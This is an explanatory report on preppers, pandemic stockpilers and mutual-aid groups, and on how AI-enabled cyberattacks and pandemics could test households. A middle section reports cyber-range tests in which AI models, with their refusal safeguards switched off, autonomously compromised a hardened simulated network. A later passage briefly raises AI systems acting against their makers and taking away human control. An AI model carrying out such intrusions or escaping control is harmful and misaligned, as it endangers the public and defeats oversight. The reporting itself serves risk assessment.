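# Preppers, Pandemic Stockpilers and Mutual-Aid Groups in AI-Enabled Disasters

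## Who prepares for disasters outside official organisations

Governments, utilities, emergency services and large charities such as the Red Cross do most of the organised work of preparing for disasters. Millions of private individuals also prepare, and they fall into three overlapping communities. Preppers store supplies and learn skills to get through a disaster without outside help, and they prepare far more than a household that might keep a torch and bottled water for storms. Pandemic stockpilers keep masks, medicines and food at home to avoid infection during an epidemic. Mutual-aid groups are volunteers who organise themselves to exchange help as equals, with no charity or agency in charge.

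Interest in preparing for disasters rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, after a run of failures in travel, banking and communications systems. Lotz (2026) reported in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* that sales at one American survival retailer jumped 450% between 27 October and 16 November compared with the weeks before, and that most of the recent buyers were new customers. Fear of AI-led cyberattacks was one reason, although officials said the failures had no broad connection. Diaz (2026) reported in *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* that many people online were turning to preppers to learn self-reliance. AI could cause or worsen cyberattacks on infrastructure and engineered pandemics, both of which would severely test these households and groups.

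### Infrastructure, resilience and all-hazards preparation

Critical infrastructure means the systems that daily life depends on, such as power, water, food supply, payments, health care and communications. A failure in one system can spread to others. For example, water pumps and card terminals need electricity. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), 42% of 10,791 adults thought it likely or very likely that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would affect their local area within two years. The same share expected dangerously hot weather.

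Resilience is the capacity to keep functioning during a disruption, or to recover soon afterwards. The UK Government (2026) says it aims to be able to "adapt to and absorb" threats. Storing a week's water doesn't prevent a pumping station from failing, but it makes a family more resilient if the station does fail.

All-hazards preparation means preparing for the effects that many disasters share instead of for one predicted event. A flood, an ice storm and an attack on the power grid can each cut off a home's electricity and water, and the same stored water is useful in all three. A household store is the food, water, medicine, power and cash kept at home for use when supply fails. People can build one without having to guess which disaster will come. However, a house fire destroys the store, and an epidemic may make contact with other people dangerous without cutting off the electricity.

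### What members own, practise and spend time on

*Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns* (Mills, 2018) sorts preppers' concerns into food, water, shelter, security and medicine. A typical prepper owns preserved food, stored water, medical supplies and some means of self-defence, and has a plan to leave for somewhere safer ("bugging out") or turn the home into a base ("bugging in"). Much of the kit is ordinary. In *Prepper Misconceptions and Takeaways* (Lerner, 2019), the anthropologist Chad Huddleston lists a bag packed to last three days, a first-aid kit that its owner knows how to use, and copies of driving licence and insurance papers in a safe place. Preppers spend evenings and weekends on the hobby, packing and repacking the bag, taking courses and comparing equipment on forums.

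Chris Ellis, a US Army officer who studies preparedness, describes five loose types of prepper in *‘Resilient Citizens’ Empowers Americans to Embrace Preparedness* (2025). Homesteaders concentrate on growing food, Sentinels on guns, and the Interdependent on community. Noahs build bunkers against nuclear war or the collapse of the grid, and the Faithful prepare their souls for the end of days. Individuals often fit more than one type.

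A pandemic stockpiler's cupboard may look like a prepper's, with more masks, medicines and disinfectant, but its purpose is to let the household avoid contact with other people rather than manage without services. Pandemic stockpilers therefore spend their time following reports of new cases and working out how long the household could stay indoors.

Members of a mutual-aid group may share little more than a list of phone numbers, a group chat and a borrowed kitchen or van. They spend their time matching requests with offers, cooking, delivering and checking on neighbours. They can be hard to tell apart from preppers. In *Prepper vs community builder*, Renouf describes a household with generators, satellite communicators, stored water and cash reserves, whose children learn bushcraft, but still declines the label "prepper". For Renouf, the difference is how people prepare and whom they expect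 to prepare with.

### No common command, budget or membership list

None of the three communities has a headquarters. The American Prepper Network, one of the larger named groups, was in 2014 a website that its founder ran in his spare time. The Prepper Journal (2014) gives it about 50,000 subscribers, 130,000 Facebook fans and a map that people could use to find and meet nearby groups. Nobody on the site could give orders to anyone else. SAPIENS's *The End of the World as We Know It* describes how Zombie Squad, which six Red Cross volunteers started in June 2003 to attract younger people, grew in a similar way into local chapters and an online forum.

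Distrust helps to keep preppers scattered. Grinnell College's *Preppers*, a guide to the subculture, links preppers' diffuse networks to their belief that other people are likelier to harm than help in an emergency. Secrecy also helps to keep them apart. *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* (Sinclair, Campbell and Browne, 2019) reports that European preppers are preoccupied with "op-sec", or operational security, which means keeping the location of their supplies secret. Mutual-aid groups reject central command on principle, and pandemic forums lack it because anyone with an internet connection can join.

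An emergency planner who wants to work with preppers has no office to call, and no leader can commit members to a plan. But the communities also have no single point of failure.

### From fallout shelters to prepping

American prepping began with the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s. According to Grinnell College's guide, the federal government built no public bunkers and encouraged families to build and stock shelters at home. Companies sold them the supplies. In his archival work on the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations, Ellis argues that this campaign backfired and led to more than fifty years of scorn for people who prepare.

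By the 1970s, "survivalist" was the usual word for someone who aimed to be self-sufficient in a disaster. The movement came to include racist, religious and anti-communist groups, and part of it turned against the federal government. Deadly confrontations at Ruby Ridge and Waco, and then the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, badly damaged the word's reputation. In the 2000s many survivalists without a political programme began to call themselves preppers instead, but television soon gave preppers the same image.

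The larger growth came after about 2008. Official help had arrived slowly after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the financial crisis followed. Mills uses the trade that serves preppers to gauge this growth, because there is no register of preppers. Preserved-food companies reported revenue increases of as much as 708% from about 2007 or 2008, and one estimate put the wider industry at half a billion dollars a year. Between March 2014 and May 2015 the United States had 46 survival expos, which typically drew thousands of visitors each. No such circuit had existed ten years earlier. Sales are an imperfect guide to the number of preppers, because one enthusiast can buy as much as twenty beginners. Expos are better evidence because they depend on many people attending.

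Preppers also became more politically diverse. Grinnell College's guide describes liberals who prepare for climate change or civil unrest, and city dwellers, often from ethnic minorities, who concluded from Hurricane Katrina that the government might not come to help them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many households then saw empty shop shelves for the first time.

Pandemic forums began separately from prepping, in the mid-2000s, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing people in Asia and health agencies feared that it would start to spread easily between humans. Volunteers set up sites such as Flu Wiki and FluTrackers, where they gathered and translated local news of suspected cases and discussed what to store. Mills mentions government advice at the time to keep food, water and medicine at home in case of a flu pandemic. The forums formed around news of one disease, while preppers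 were concerned with many threats, a range they had inherited from the Cold War.

Mutual aid is far older than prepping or pandemic stockpiling. In 1787 Black residents of Philadelphia founded the Free African Society, whose members paid into a fund to support one another in sickness and widowhood. They also nursed the sick during the city's yellow fever epidemic of 1793. British friendly societies worked in a similar way in the nineteenth century. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin developed a theory of the practice, arguing that cooperation helps species survive as much as competition does. Modern disaster groups adopted the practice and often the politics associated with it. They include Common Ground in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, Occupy Sandy in 2012, and thousands of neighbourhood groups during Covid-19.

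### Huddleston's fieldwork in the Midwest

Chad Huddleston knew little about preppers when he went to one of their meetings in St. Louis, Missouri, in 2008. In SAPIENS's *For Preppers, the Apocalypse Is Just Another Disaster*, he describes finding a bright banquet hall instead of the shadowy back room he had expected, and a sign-in sheet where people had written their names, phone numbers and emails. He then studied one group of about 50 preppers intensively for three years, continued the fieldwork afterwards, and spoke with several dozen others online and in person.

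Most of them reported having enough food and water for a few weeks to a few months. They bought medical supplies together in bulk, and almost all owned at least one gun. They worried about power cuts, house fires, gas leaks, tornadoes and floods, and perhaps a little about civil unrest. They had full-time jobs and children who played weekend sports, and none lived in a secret bunker.

Huddleston describes at length how the group trained together in classrooms and at campsites. One of their sayings was "The more you know, the lighter your bag", meaning that skills reduce how much equipment a person needs to carry. Members learned to light fires with whatever was at hand, filter water, sharpen knives, navigate by the stars, identify edible plants and trap small animals. They also practised packing a gunshot wound, treating shock and doing triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when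 there are many casualties.

Some of this training involved the authorities. In October 2010 Huddleston joined an exercise in which preppers played terrorists and police officers tried to defeat them. Several officers admitted afterwards that the preppers made them nervous, because they had the same tactical skills as the police and many owned civilian versions of police rifles. Some of the officers relaxed after more sessions together. Within a couple of years, their commander had grown familiar enough with these preppers to be open to calling on a few of them in a crisis.

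The preppers Huddleston studied felt that they could not, or should not, rely entirely on government to rescue them. They aimed to become "their own first responders", as he told Lerner. They also felt some duty to other people. Many gave monthly talks at libraries and local businesses on household disaster plans and first aid. They helped after nearby tornadoes and floods, and gave supplies to neighbours when ice storms cut the power. A handful reportedly travelled to New Orleans after Katrina to clean up and hand out food and water. The preppers did not see themselves as guardians of the community or act as vigilantes.

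This sympathetic evidence comes from a researcher who became a prepper himself, and it covers one region and a group sociable enough to hold meetings. The account of the Katrina trip comes from the members themselves. Studies of other preppers are less reassuring. The Europeans whom Sinclair and colleagues interviewed described themselves as generous to neighbours during power cuts and water repairs, but implied that in a serious collapse people would look after only themselves and neighbours would be the main threat. The University of Liverpool's *The dark side of preparing for disaster* reports on mothers who stored goods in case Brexit disrupted supplies. The mothers called unprepared parents lazy and feckless, and expected hard choices about whom to help.

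These findings are more consistent than they first appear, because nearly all the help that Huddleston records came in short, local emergencies, when the helpers could expect shops to reopen within days. Nobody has observed how the same people would behave in the second month of a blackout, and they may not know themselves.

### How many people prepare

Mills cites estimates of three to five million American preppers but says an exact count is impossible. Newer estimates are several times higher, and much of the difference comes from the definition of a prepper.

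Most counts of preppers rely on a household survey that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US government's disaster agency, has run every year since 2013. The survey asks how long people could live at home without publicly provided water, power or transport. Ellis's *Prepper demographics updated with 2020 FEMA survey data* counts anyone who answered 31 days or more as a "Resilient Citizen", his term for a prepper. By that definition, there were 14.9 million preppers in 2020, or nearly 6% of people, up from about 4% in 2017. Counting only those who answered 97 days, the highest answer the survey allowed, reduces the 2020 figure to 6.7 million.

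In 2021 FEMA began asking about power and water separately, and offered bands such as "more than three months" instead of asking for a number of days. Ellis treated the top two bands as equivalent to his old threshold and got 21.5 million, or 8.3%. Covid-19 may well have pushed the true number up, but nobody can say how much of the extra 6.6 million is due to new preppers and how much to the new wording. The same problem affects the most quoted claim in the field, Ellis's statement that the number of Americans able to last a month doubled from under 10 million to over 20 million between 2017 and 2023, because the questions changed between those years.

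Looser definitions give much larger numbers. The 2026 estimate from TruePrepper, an enthusiasts' site, is 24.5 million preppers, or 9.1% of adults. In FEMA's 2023 survey, 51% of adults believed they were prepared for a disaster. Reality Studies' *How Many Americans Are Preppers?* cites a 2024 figure of 83% who had taken at least three preparedness actions, but counts only about 6% as preppers. Primal Survivor's *How Many Preppers and Survivalists are there in the USA?* claims almost 150 million "survivalists", but its description of a survivalist covers anyone who prepares for emergencies in which food or water may run short.

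Ellis's figure of 15 to 20 million is the best available guide for a long infrastructure failure because it estimates how many people could stay at home for weeks. It is probably too high, since people were answering by telephone about a situation most had never tried, and no one checked their supplies. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, which summarises FEMA's 2024 survey, notes that supplies are common but that few people could last more than two weeks without water or power.

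Counting people by the supplies they keep also finds a different group from those who come to meetings. Most of the preppers Huddleston met were white men between 25 and 45, many of them in technology jobs. Ellis's Resilient Citizens, many of whom would probably never call themselves preppers, had an average age of 52.6, and two-thirds lived in urban areas.

In Britain, too, more people have emergency supplies than feel prepared. YouGov's *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile* also reports that almost a quarter of the public had bought items for a stockpile in the past month. Yet in the Cabinet Office survey, which ran from February to May 2026, only 13% felt that their household was largely or totally prepared.

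Pandemic stockpilers and mutual-aid groups are even harder to count. FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024) had a pandemic sample of 7,604 people, compared with about 500 for each other hazard, but a person who has a box of masks is not necessarily planning to stay indoors for a month. Counting forum accounts is no better, since many readers never register. Most mutual-aid groups form after a disaster strikes and dissolve when it has passed, so a census on an ordinary day would miss most of the people who would later join.

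## How AI-enabled attacks could reach households, and when preparation matters

Attacks on infrastructure usually affect households indirectly. Attackers interfere with equipment at a shop, a utility or a bank, the operator loses control of a service, and households find out when the service stops. Staff can intervene at each stage, so an attack on the equipment may succeed without customers losing anything they need.

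### How one failure causes others

How soon a household notices an attack depends on buffers, the stocks and spare capacity that keep a service going after something breaks. Food has large buffers, because supermarkets and warehouses hold stock and most kitchens contain a few days' meals. Mains electricity has almost none, because supply has to match demand from second to second, so homes lose power almost immediately after a failure. Water falls in between, since a full reservoir or water tower can supply the taps for a time after the pumps stop. A payment failure immediately affects shoppers without cash, even though their money is still in the bank. Medical buffers vary by patient. Someone with a month's tablets can wait for the pharmacy to reopen, but a powered breathing machine will run only until its battery is empty if the electricity fails.

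Buffers drain faster when several services fail together. A supermarket in a blackout needs a generator to keep its freezers cold, the generator needs diesel, and the pumps at the filling station need electricity. Some dependencies are circular. Engineers use telephone and data networks to coordinate the restart of a power grid, and those networks need power. Batteries and fuel tanks prevent these problems during a short failure but run out during a long one.

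A fault can also spread within a single network. On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped departures nationwide for several hours. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) describes a flood of data on the network that carries controllers' radio calls and radar. It reportedly disrupted more than half of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude flights. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, but the FAA counted more than 12,000 cancellations that day, and delays continued while airlines repositioned crews and planes. Investigators first looked at a newly installed router in Arkansas. The contractor later said that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages (Associated Press, *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground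 stop*, 2026).

Three days later, thousands of Americans had trouble reaching their bank accounts. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Bank of America and Citigroup had no faults in their own systems, but their customers could face delays when sending money to Chase customers or receiving it from them. The owner of Zelle, a service for sending money between people at different banks, said it was fully operational, but users reported it as down.

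Neither failure was caused by an attack. Chase ruled out an attack, the FAA's contractor described a technical failure, and Associated Press' *US bank outages* (2026) treats the banking trouble as unrelated to the flight stoppage or to a Microsoft outage the day before. People had some reason to suspect an attack, because the failures came within weeks of real attacks on refrigerators in Europe. Some shoppers stocked up, and rumours of a national blackout spread.

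A household can't easily tell a fault from an attack, and at first it may not need to. Banknotes kept at home are equally useful whether a software bug or an attacker has disabled the cash machine. The cause matters more for what happens next. After the flight stoppage, the FAA switched off the relevant function on about 60 similar routers to prevent a repeat, but an attacker can respond to a fix like that by looking for another way in.

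### The refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers, the computers that regulate fridges and freezers, at about 700 French shops. The equipment began to heat food instead of cooling it, and some units reached 50°C. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by French government cyber specialists, records heavy losses of stock and at least 15 fires. Most of the victims belonged to large chains such as Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, but the attack also hit several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food-processing plants. Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) repeats a French broadcaster's estimate of several million euros in losses.

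The effect on most households was small. France has about 10,000 supermarkets (Canelakes, 2026, *'Of extreme gravity'*), so the attack left more than nine in ten undamaged. Customers who found the freezers empty could usually go to another shop, and the tins, rice and flour in the damaged shop were still good. A day or two of food at home would have been enough for a family.

Three weeks later, more suspected cyberattacks hit supermarket freezers in other countries. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reported more than 50 affected shops in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a limited number in Sweden. A Swedish supermarket manager said hot air blew into the freezers and staff could not change the temperature. Later totals vary with what reporters counted. Canelakes gives at least 115 supermarkets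 in seven countries, while *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) also includes other businesses, such as British meat suppliers, and gives at least 11 countries.

Early detection greatly limited losses. In ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), a butcher in Athens says staff who started work at 4 a.m. noticed that one refrigeration unit's setting had jumped to 150°C. A technician took two hours to regain control, and the meat did not spoil. On the night of the second wave, attackers also reached cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. Staff quickly corrected the temperatures and lost no blood products. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) credits monitoring independent of the compromised system.

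The blood service's escape still worried hospitals, because blood, vaccines and some drugs spoil like food and are harder to replace. *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a group that shares threat information among health providers urged its members to secure their systems. *It's not just supermarkets* (Lotz, 2026) warns that attackers could exploit similar weaknesses in health care. A patient could then lose treatment even if the hospital had power, water and a full staff.

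Spoiled food can also reach a household when there is no shortage. On 5 November, five US agencies warned operators that an attack could stop them from seeing the current temperature, and that customers might fall ill from products stored too warm. A home cook can't tell whether a frozen chicken thawed and refroze before it went on sale. Stored food protects a household from spoiled food only if it hears about the problem and stops eating what it bought.

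American investigators were already examining refrigeration failures that had occurred at six or more military grocery stores in late August. The Pentagon began to treat the failures as a suspected hack after the French attack. Canelakes notes that nobody has publicly connected them with the events in Europe.

### Who was responsible, and whether AI played a part

On 9 November France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, blamed the October attack on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. CERT-FR identified a cyber unit within the Corps called Shahid Kaveh. Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' infrastructure. They also linked that infrastructure to the scouting of equipment at small power and water plants, done in a way they associate with the unit. A propaganda outlet tied to Shahid Kaveh publicised the attack on 13 October, though it could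 have been publicising someone else's work. The Paris prosecutor requested international arrest warrants. Iran had not responded publicly by the evening of the announcement.

The French findings do not cover the second wave. Two pro-Russian groups released a video on 4 November claiming the supermarket attacks, but DomainTools Investigations points out that every detail in it was already public. Romania's national cybersecurity director called the incidents technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. Katrien Eggers, a spokesperson for Belgium's national cybersecurity centre, told Martin that investigators might never identify the attackers. DomainTools Investigations says that neither the French attribution nor the Russian claims have been independently verified.

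The French account deserves more weight than the others because France's intelligence services and cyber agency reached their conclusion together and named individual commanders, and prosecutors have begun a case that may test the evidence in court. Iran is therefore the most likely culprit for October. It is still unclear who was responsible for November, since a second group could have copied a method that had just been reported across Europe.

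No public evidence shows that AI was involved in either wave. The evidence CERT-FR lists for its attribution includes no sign of it, and Eggers did not know whether the attackers in Belgium had used it. The attackers did not need AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that France's cybersecurity agency ruled out a sophisticated attack and blamed basic security failings. British officials mentioned unchanged factory passwords. Attackers had also sabotaged refrigeration in Russian supermarkets around the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, long before AI models could do much to help them.

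However, an attack this simple would look much the same with or without AI. AI might let a few people attack many more sites than they could by hand, but a damaged freezer is not evidence of that. Eggers was worried about the wider trend and said that the use of AI to find and exploit weaknesses had risen sharply within about six months. Her comment is good evidence of what a national agency was seeing in general, but not of how anyone attacked these shops.

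### How a cyberattack differs from a storm

Household preparedness advice comes mostly from experience with storms, floods and earthquakes. A storm usually hits a limited area, so electricity companies elsewhere can send crews, supermarkets can divert lorries, and families can drive to relatives who still have power. Forecasters often give a few days' warning, and once the storm has passed, repairs can start with little fear that it will return the next week.

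A cyberattack can hit places that are far apart if they use similar equipment. Shops in Sweden and Luxembourg had trouble on the same night because they used similar controllers. An attack on several electricity companies' systems could in principle cause a wide-area disruption, a failure that hits so many places at once that few unaffected places can send help. The French attack was nationwide but fell well short of this, because it hit only about 7% of supermarkets. If it had disabled most of them, or the refrigerated warehouses that supply them, going to another shop across town would not have helped.

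Skilled workers may then become the scarcest resource. The head of one Belgian installation company, Sabcobel, began sending out technicians at 1 a.m. The company knew of around 20 affected units among the hundreds it managed, and they needed physical work, not just a software update. A company of that size can manage 20 units in a night, but 2,000 would have meant waits of days or weeks, and competitors could not have lent technicians because their own customers would have been waiting too.

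Attacks can also recur while the original weakness remains, so a household that uses up its supplies in the first disruption may face a second before it has restocked. This is less common with storms. Many of the affected controllers were discontinued models that no longer received security updates, and European law did not require their makers to fix them. Stricter EU rules begin in December 2027.

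Finally, uncertainty about the cause makes it hard to estimate on the first day how long a failure will last. An electricity company can count fallen poles after a storm and publish a repair date. After an attack, engineers may not know whether the intruder is still present, and they may keep a working system switched off until they do. False readings can delay them further. But an attack often leaves cables, pipes and machines intact, so service may return within hours, as it did for the butcher in Athens. Damage from an ice storm can take weeks to repair.

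### What AI could do in cyber tests by December 2026

The refrigeration attacks succeeded against badly protected equipment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has been measuring what such models can do against stronger protection in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reports that two OpenAI models compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help.

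The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work, and no human defenders were watching the network or trying to remove the intruder. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. The test was hard in other respects, because the institute had strengthened the network's protection and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research.

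Progress was fast. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended range until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A criminal group that had to employ skilled people for such work would choose its targets carefully, but at that price it could afford to fail often. The institute concluded that the result supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had given both models.

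Weeks before those results, an emergency showed how AI can affect ordinary websites even when defenders use it. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

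Five days after the fixes appeared, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The public had lost some access to news and reference sites, mainly because their owners had restricted it as a precaution. A water company or a bank could do the same, so households need to be able to cope with precautionary shutdowns as well as successful attacks.

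### From a simulated network to a real utility

Taking control of a company's computers is only one stage in stopping a physical service, so the institute's result does not mean that an AI model could black out a city for $168. Water and electricity companies often have separate control systems, safety devices that work without a computer, and staff who can operate valves or switches by hand. Utilities also differ, so a method that works at one may fail at another. Real defenders may notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. During the second refrigeration wave, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worked through the night to contact organisations with exposed equipment.

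CERT-FR links attempted attacks on several French hydroelectric plants to the same October operation that ruined the supermarkets' food, but describes only moderate effects on the plants' equipment. The attackers, whom France considers part of a state military unit, did far more damage to freezers than to power generation that night. The plants were few and small, so this comparison is limited evidence.

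In another way, the simulation may have been harder than reality. The institute had strengthened its network, whereas many working systems run on equipment that its owners have neglected for years. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that the hardware behind food, water and electricity often received no further funding after installation. With no defenders, the test was easier than attacking a well-run utility, but its strong protection may have made it harder than attacking a small one with old equipment and no security staff. Small utilities are therefore more worrying, although an attack on one would affect fewer homes and leave more neighbours able to help.

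AI plausibly raises the chance of disruption, but nobody can yet reliably say by how much. The public record to early December 2026 contains low-cost success in a simulation, simple attacks with no proven use of AI, and a software emergency that ended without reported mass exploitation. It contains no confirmed case of an AI-led attack that left a large population without water or power for weeks. But models were failing the same tests until recently, so the lack of such a case is not a good reason for households to feel reassured about 2027.

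### The range in which preparation matters

If attacks on real utilities become common, household preparation will help in some of them and be useless in others. Ben Norman, who writes about preparing for advanced AI, set out the reasoning in July 2026. Supplies would go unused if life continued much as before, and Norman thinks even the most luxurious bunker wouldn't help if AI escaped human control and killed everyone. Preparation can change the result only in scenarios between these extremes, and he considers AI-enabled cyberattacks and pandemics the best candidates.

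People should therefore choose measures that are cheap, useful in many situations and not dependent on an exact prediction. Norman suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then returning to preventing the worst outcomes. He has little sympathy for prepping as a way of life, which he sees as more of an aesthetic than a calculated choice.

Disasters in the middle range are severe enough for preparation to matter and mild enough for prepared people to survive. Norman's lower limit needs some adjustment, because "normal life" already includes floods, power cuts and burst water mains. Supplies bought for fear of AI are therefore less likely to be wasted than his argument implies.

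The limits also differ between households. A two-day power cut is a nuisance to a healthy couple but may kill someone on a breathing machine who has no spare battery. A family with two weeks of water can manage a ten-day failure but not a three-month one unless help arrives. The October attack fell within the survivable range for a butcher who lost the week's stock, but not for most French shoppers, who could get whatever they were missing from another shop.

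Stored food would also do nothing about some disasters short of extinction. People could stay alive but permanently lose control over their governments and economies, which would be terrible. Norman concedes the general point that individuals can do only so much in advance about a world transformed for the worse.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and head of the nonprofit Evitable, wants people to focus on that upper end. When researchers asked him how individuals and societies could become more resilient as AI spreads, he replied that they were assuming humans would continue to exist. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless the world changed course, and thought extinction could be more likely than not. Extinction might come suddenly, through an AI system acting against its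 makers, or gradually, as people lost influence over the institutions they depend on.

Krueger concludes that preventing extinction should override everything else, because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

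Krueger and Norman agree more than their emphasis suggests. Norman also thinks that household supplies are useless against extinction, and also asks readers to put most of their effort into prevention. Krueger writes that other resilience work has no value if everyone dies, which leaves open what it is worth if they don't. A person can support a ban and also store water, and the £300 a family spends on supplies would rarely have gone to a campaign for a treaty.

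Preparation and prevention conflict when they draw on the same limited resource. Krueger would reject a foundation's choice to move millions of pounds from treaty work to emergency food, or a researcher's choice to give up a year of prevention work to build a bunker. But a week of preparation takes only about 2% of a working year. It might also help the researcher keep working through a disruption, although this benefit is hard to measure.

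Buying supplies could also make people feel that they have dealt with AI risk, which would weaken support for prevention. It could equally make a remote danger seem real and lead them to political action. Without evidence about which effect is stronger, the first is not a good reason to leave a household without stored water. Krueger's argument strongly supports limiting how much people spend on preparation, but it gives little support for spending nothing.

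### When preparation is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule from decision theory helps set that limit. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avoid if the disruption happened, and p the probability that it happens while the supplies are still usable. Preparation saves pL on average, so it pays when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a household's emergency supplies cost £300 and would save the family £5,000 in a serious disruption, counting emergency accommodation, lost earnings and harm to health. The supplies are worth buying if the family believes there is more than a 6% chance (300 divided by 5,000) of such a disruption before the supplies expire. If the supplies last five years, that is about 1.2% a year.

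The probability and the loss, L, must describe the same event. People who told the Cabinet Office that a cyberattack would probably affect their area were not necessarily expecting to lose £5,000. A few hours without a banking app would count as an effect, but preparing for that might save someone only a taxi fare. L must also exclude losses that supplies can't prevent, such as salary lost because an employer has no electricity for a month.

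Looking at one hazard at a time can make a good purchase seem wasteful. The same family might consider three causes of serious disruption, each of which would make the store worth £5,000 to them.

| Hazard over five years | Assumed chance | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on services | 2% | £100 |
| Storm or flood | 3% | £150 |
| Technical fault or supply failure | 2% | £100 |
| All three together | 7% | £350 |

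No single hazard reaches the 6% threshold, so a family that considered only cyberattacks would not buy the supplies. Across all three hazards, the supplies save £350 on average and cost £300, so they are worth buying. The £350 figure assumes that the family restocks after using its supplies, which costs extra. If the supplies can be used only once, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one disruption. For independent hazards, that is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 6.8%, which is still just above the threshold.

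All-hazards preparation favours water, food and cash over specialised equipment because they are useful in more kinds of disaster. A respirator bought for an engineered pandemic does little in a flood, so the case for buying one rests mostly on the chance of a pandemic or another airborne hazard, such as wildfire smoke.

The answer depends on which costs the family includes. If preparing also takes a week that they value at £700, the cost rises to £1,000 and the threshold to 20%, well above the combined risk in the example. Most of the cost of following Norman's advice is therefore the week it takes, and an afternoon may be better value. It also makes sense to calculate the threshold for each item separately. If £20 of stored water saves £500 in a disruption, it is worth buying when the probability of disruption is above 4%. For a £100 gadget that adds only £400 of protection, the threshold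 is 25%.

Averages can understate or overstate the case for preparing in poorer households. A family without savings may be unable to absorb a £5,000 loss, so it has reason to prepare at a lower probability than the rule suggests. But the same family may need the £300 for this month's rent. In that case, refilling a few bottles with tap water makes more sense than buying a complete kit, and public help may be the only realistic protection against a longer failure.

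The family could also account for Krueger's pessimism. If they thought there was a 50% chance that extinction would come before any of the three hazards, the combined chance of needing the supplies would fall from 7% to 3.5%, and the £300 purchase would no longer be worthwhile. But Krueger expected AI to take roughly five years to surpass human intelligence, and a survivable disruption could easily come first. The family would then need its water during the period in which he wants governments to negotiate a ban.

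## Which risks preppers choose, and why

Few preppers calculate probabilities as the cost-loss rule requires, but many reason in a similar way. They think each disaster on their list is unlikely, but they prepare because the list is long. Questionnaire studies are less flattering, and link belief in prepping to cynicism and suspicion of other people. A few AI researchers and entrepreneurs fit neither description, because they prepare for one cause that they consider quite likely.

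### What 39 preppers expected

Between March and November 2014, Mills, a criminologist at the University of Kent, interviewed 39 preppers in 18 American states. He recruited them through appeals on well-known websites that teach prepping skills. He also visited prepping families for three or four days at a time, touring their supplies, joining in medical training and helping to butcher livestock. He wanted to test the claim, common in earlier academic work, that preppers are certain civilisation will soon collapse for good.

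The preppers in the study listed terrorist attacks, foreign wars, infectious disease, damage to the power grid, natural disasters and economic collapse, but did not consider any one of these particularly likely. They also expected even a severe disaster to end. Ray thought the authorities were "gonna get it fixed eventually", probably within a few months. Phoebe ruled out plagues, zombies and an eruption of the Yellowstone volcano.

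Many participants doubted they would ever use their supplies. Monica, in New Mexico, said "I don't think I'll ever need it" and hoped she was right. Ten called their preparations an insurance policy, and another compared them to a seatbelt. Patrick argued, without giving figures, that the odds of some disaster affecting a person or their children in a lifetime were "actually not so slim", which is the case for all-hazards preparation.

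Their supplies were consistent with what they told Mills. Most people had enough for a few months at most. Floyd, in rural Georgia, had 90 to 180 days of food for his family, while Stacey, in east Texas, had enough for between a few weeks and a couple of months. The supplies fitted into garages, spare bedrooms and cupboards under the stairs. Only one married couple had a bunker, and none of the others wanted one. Money and space also limit what people store, so a small store doesn't prove modest expectations. But participants often said they already had more than they expected to need, which suggests that cost was not the main reason they stopped adding to their supplies.

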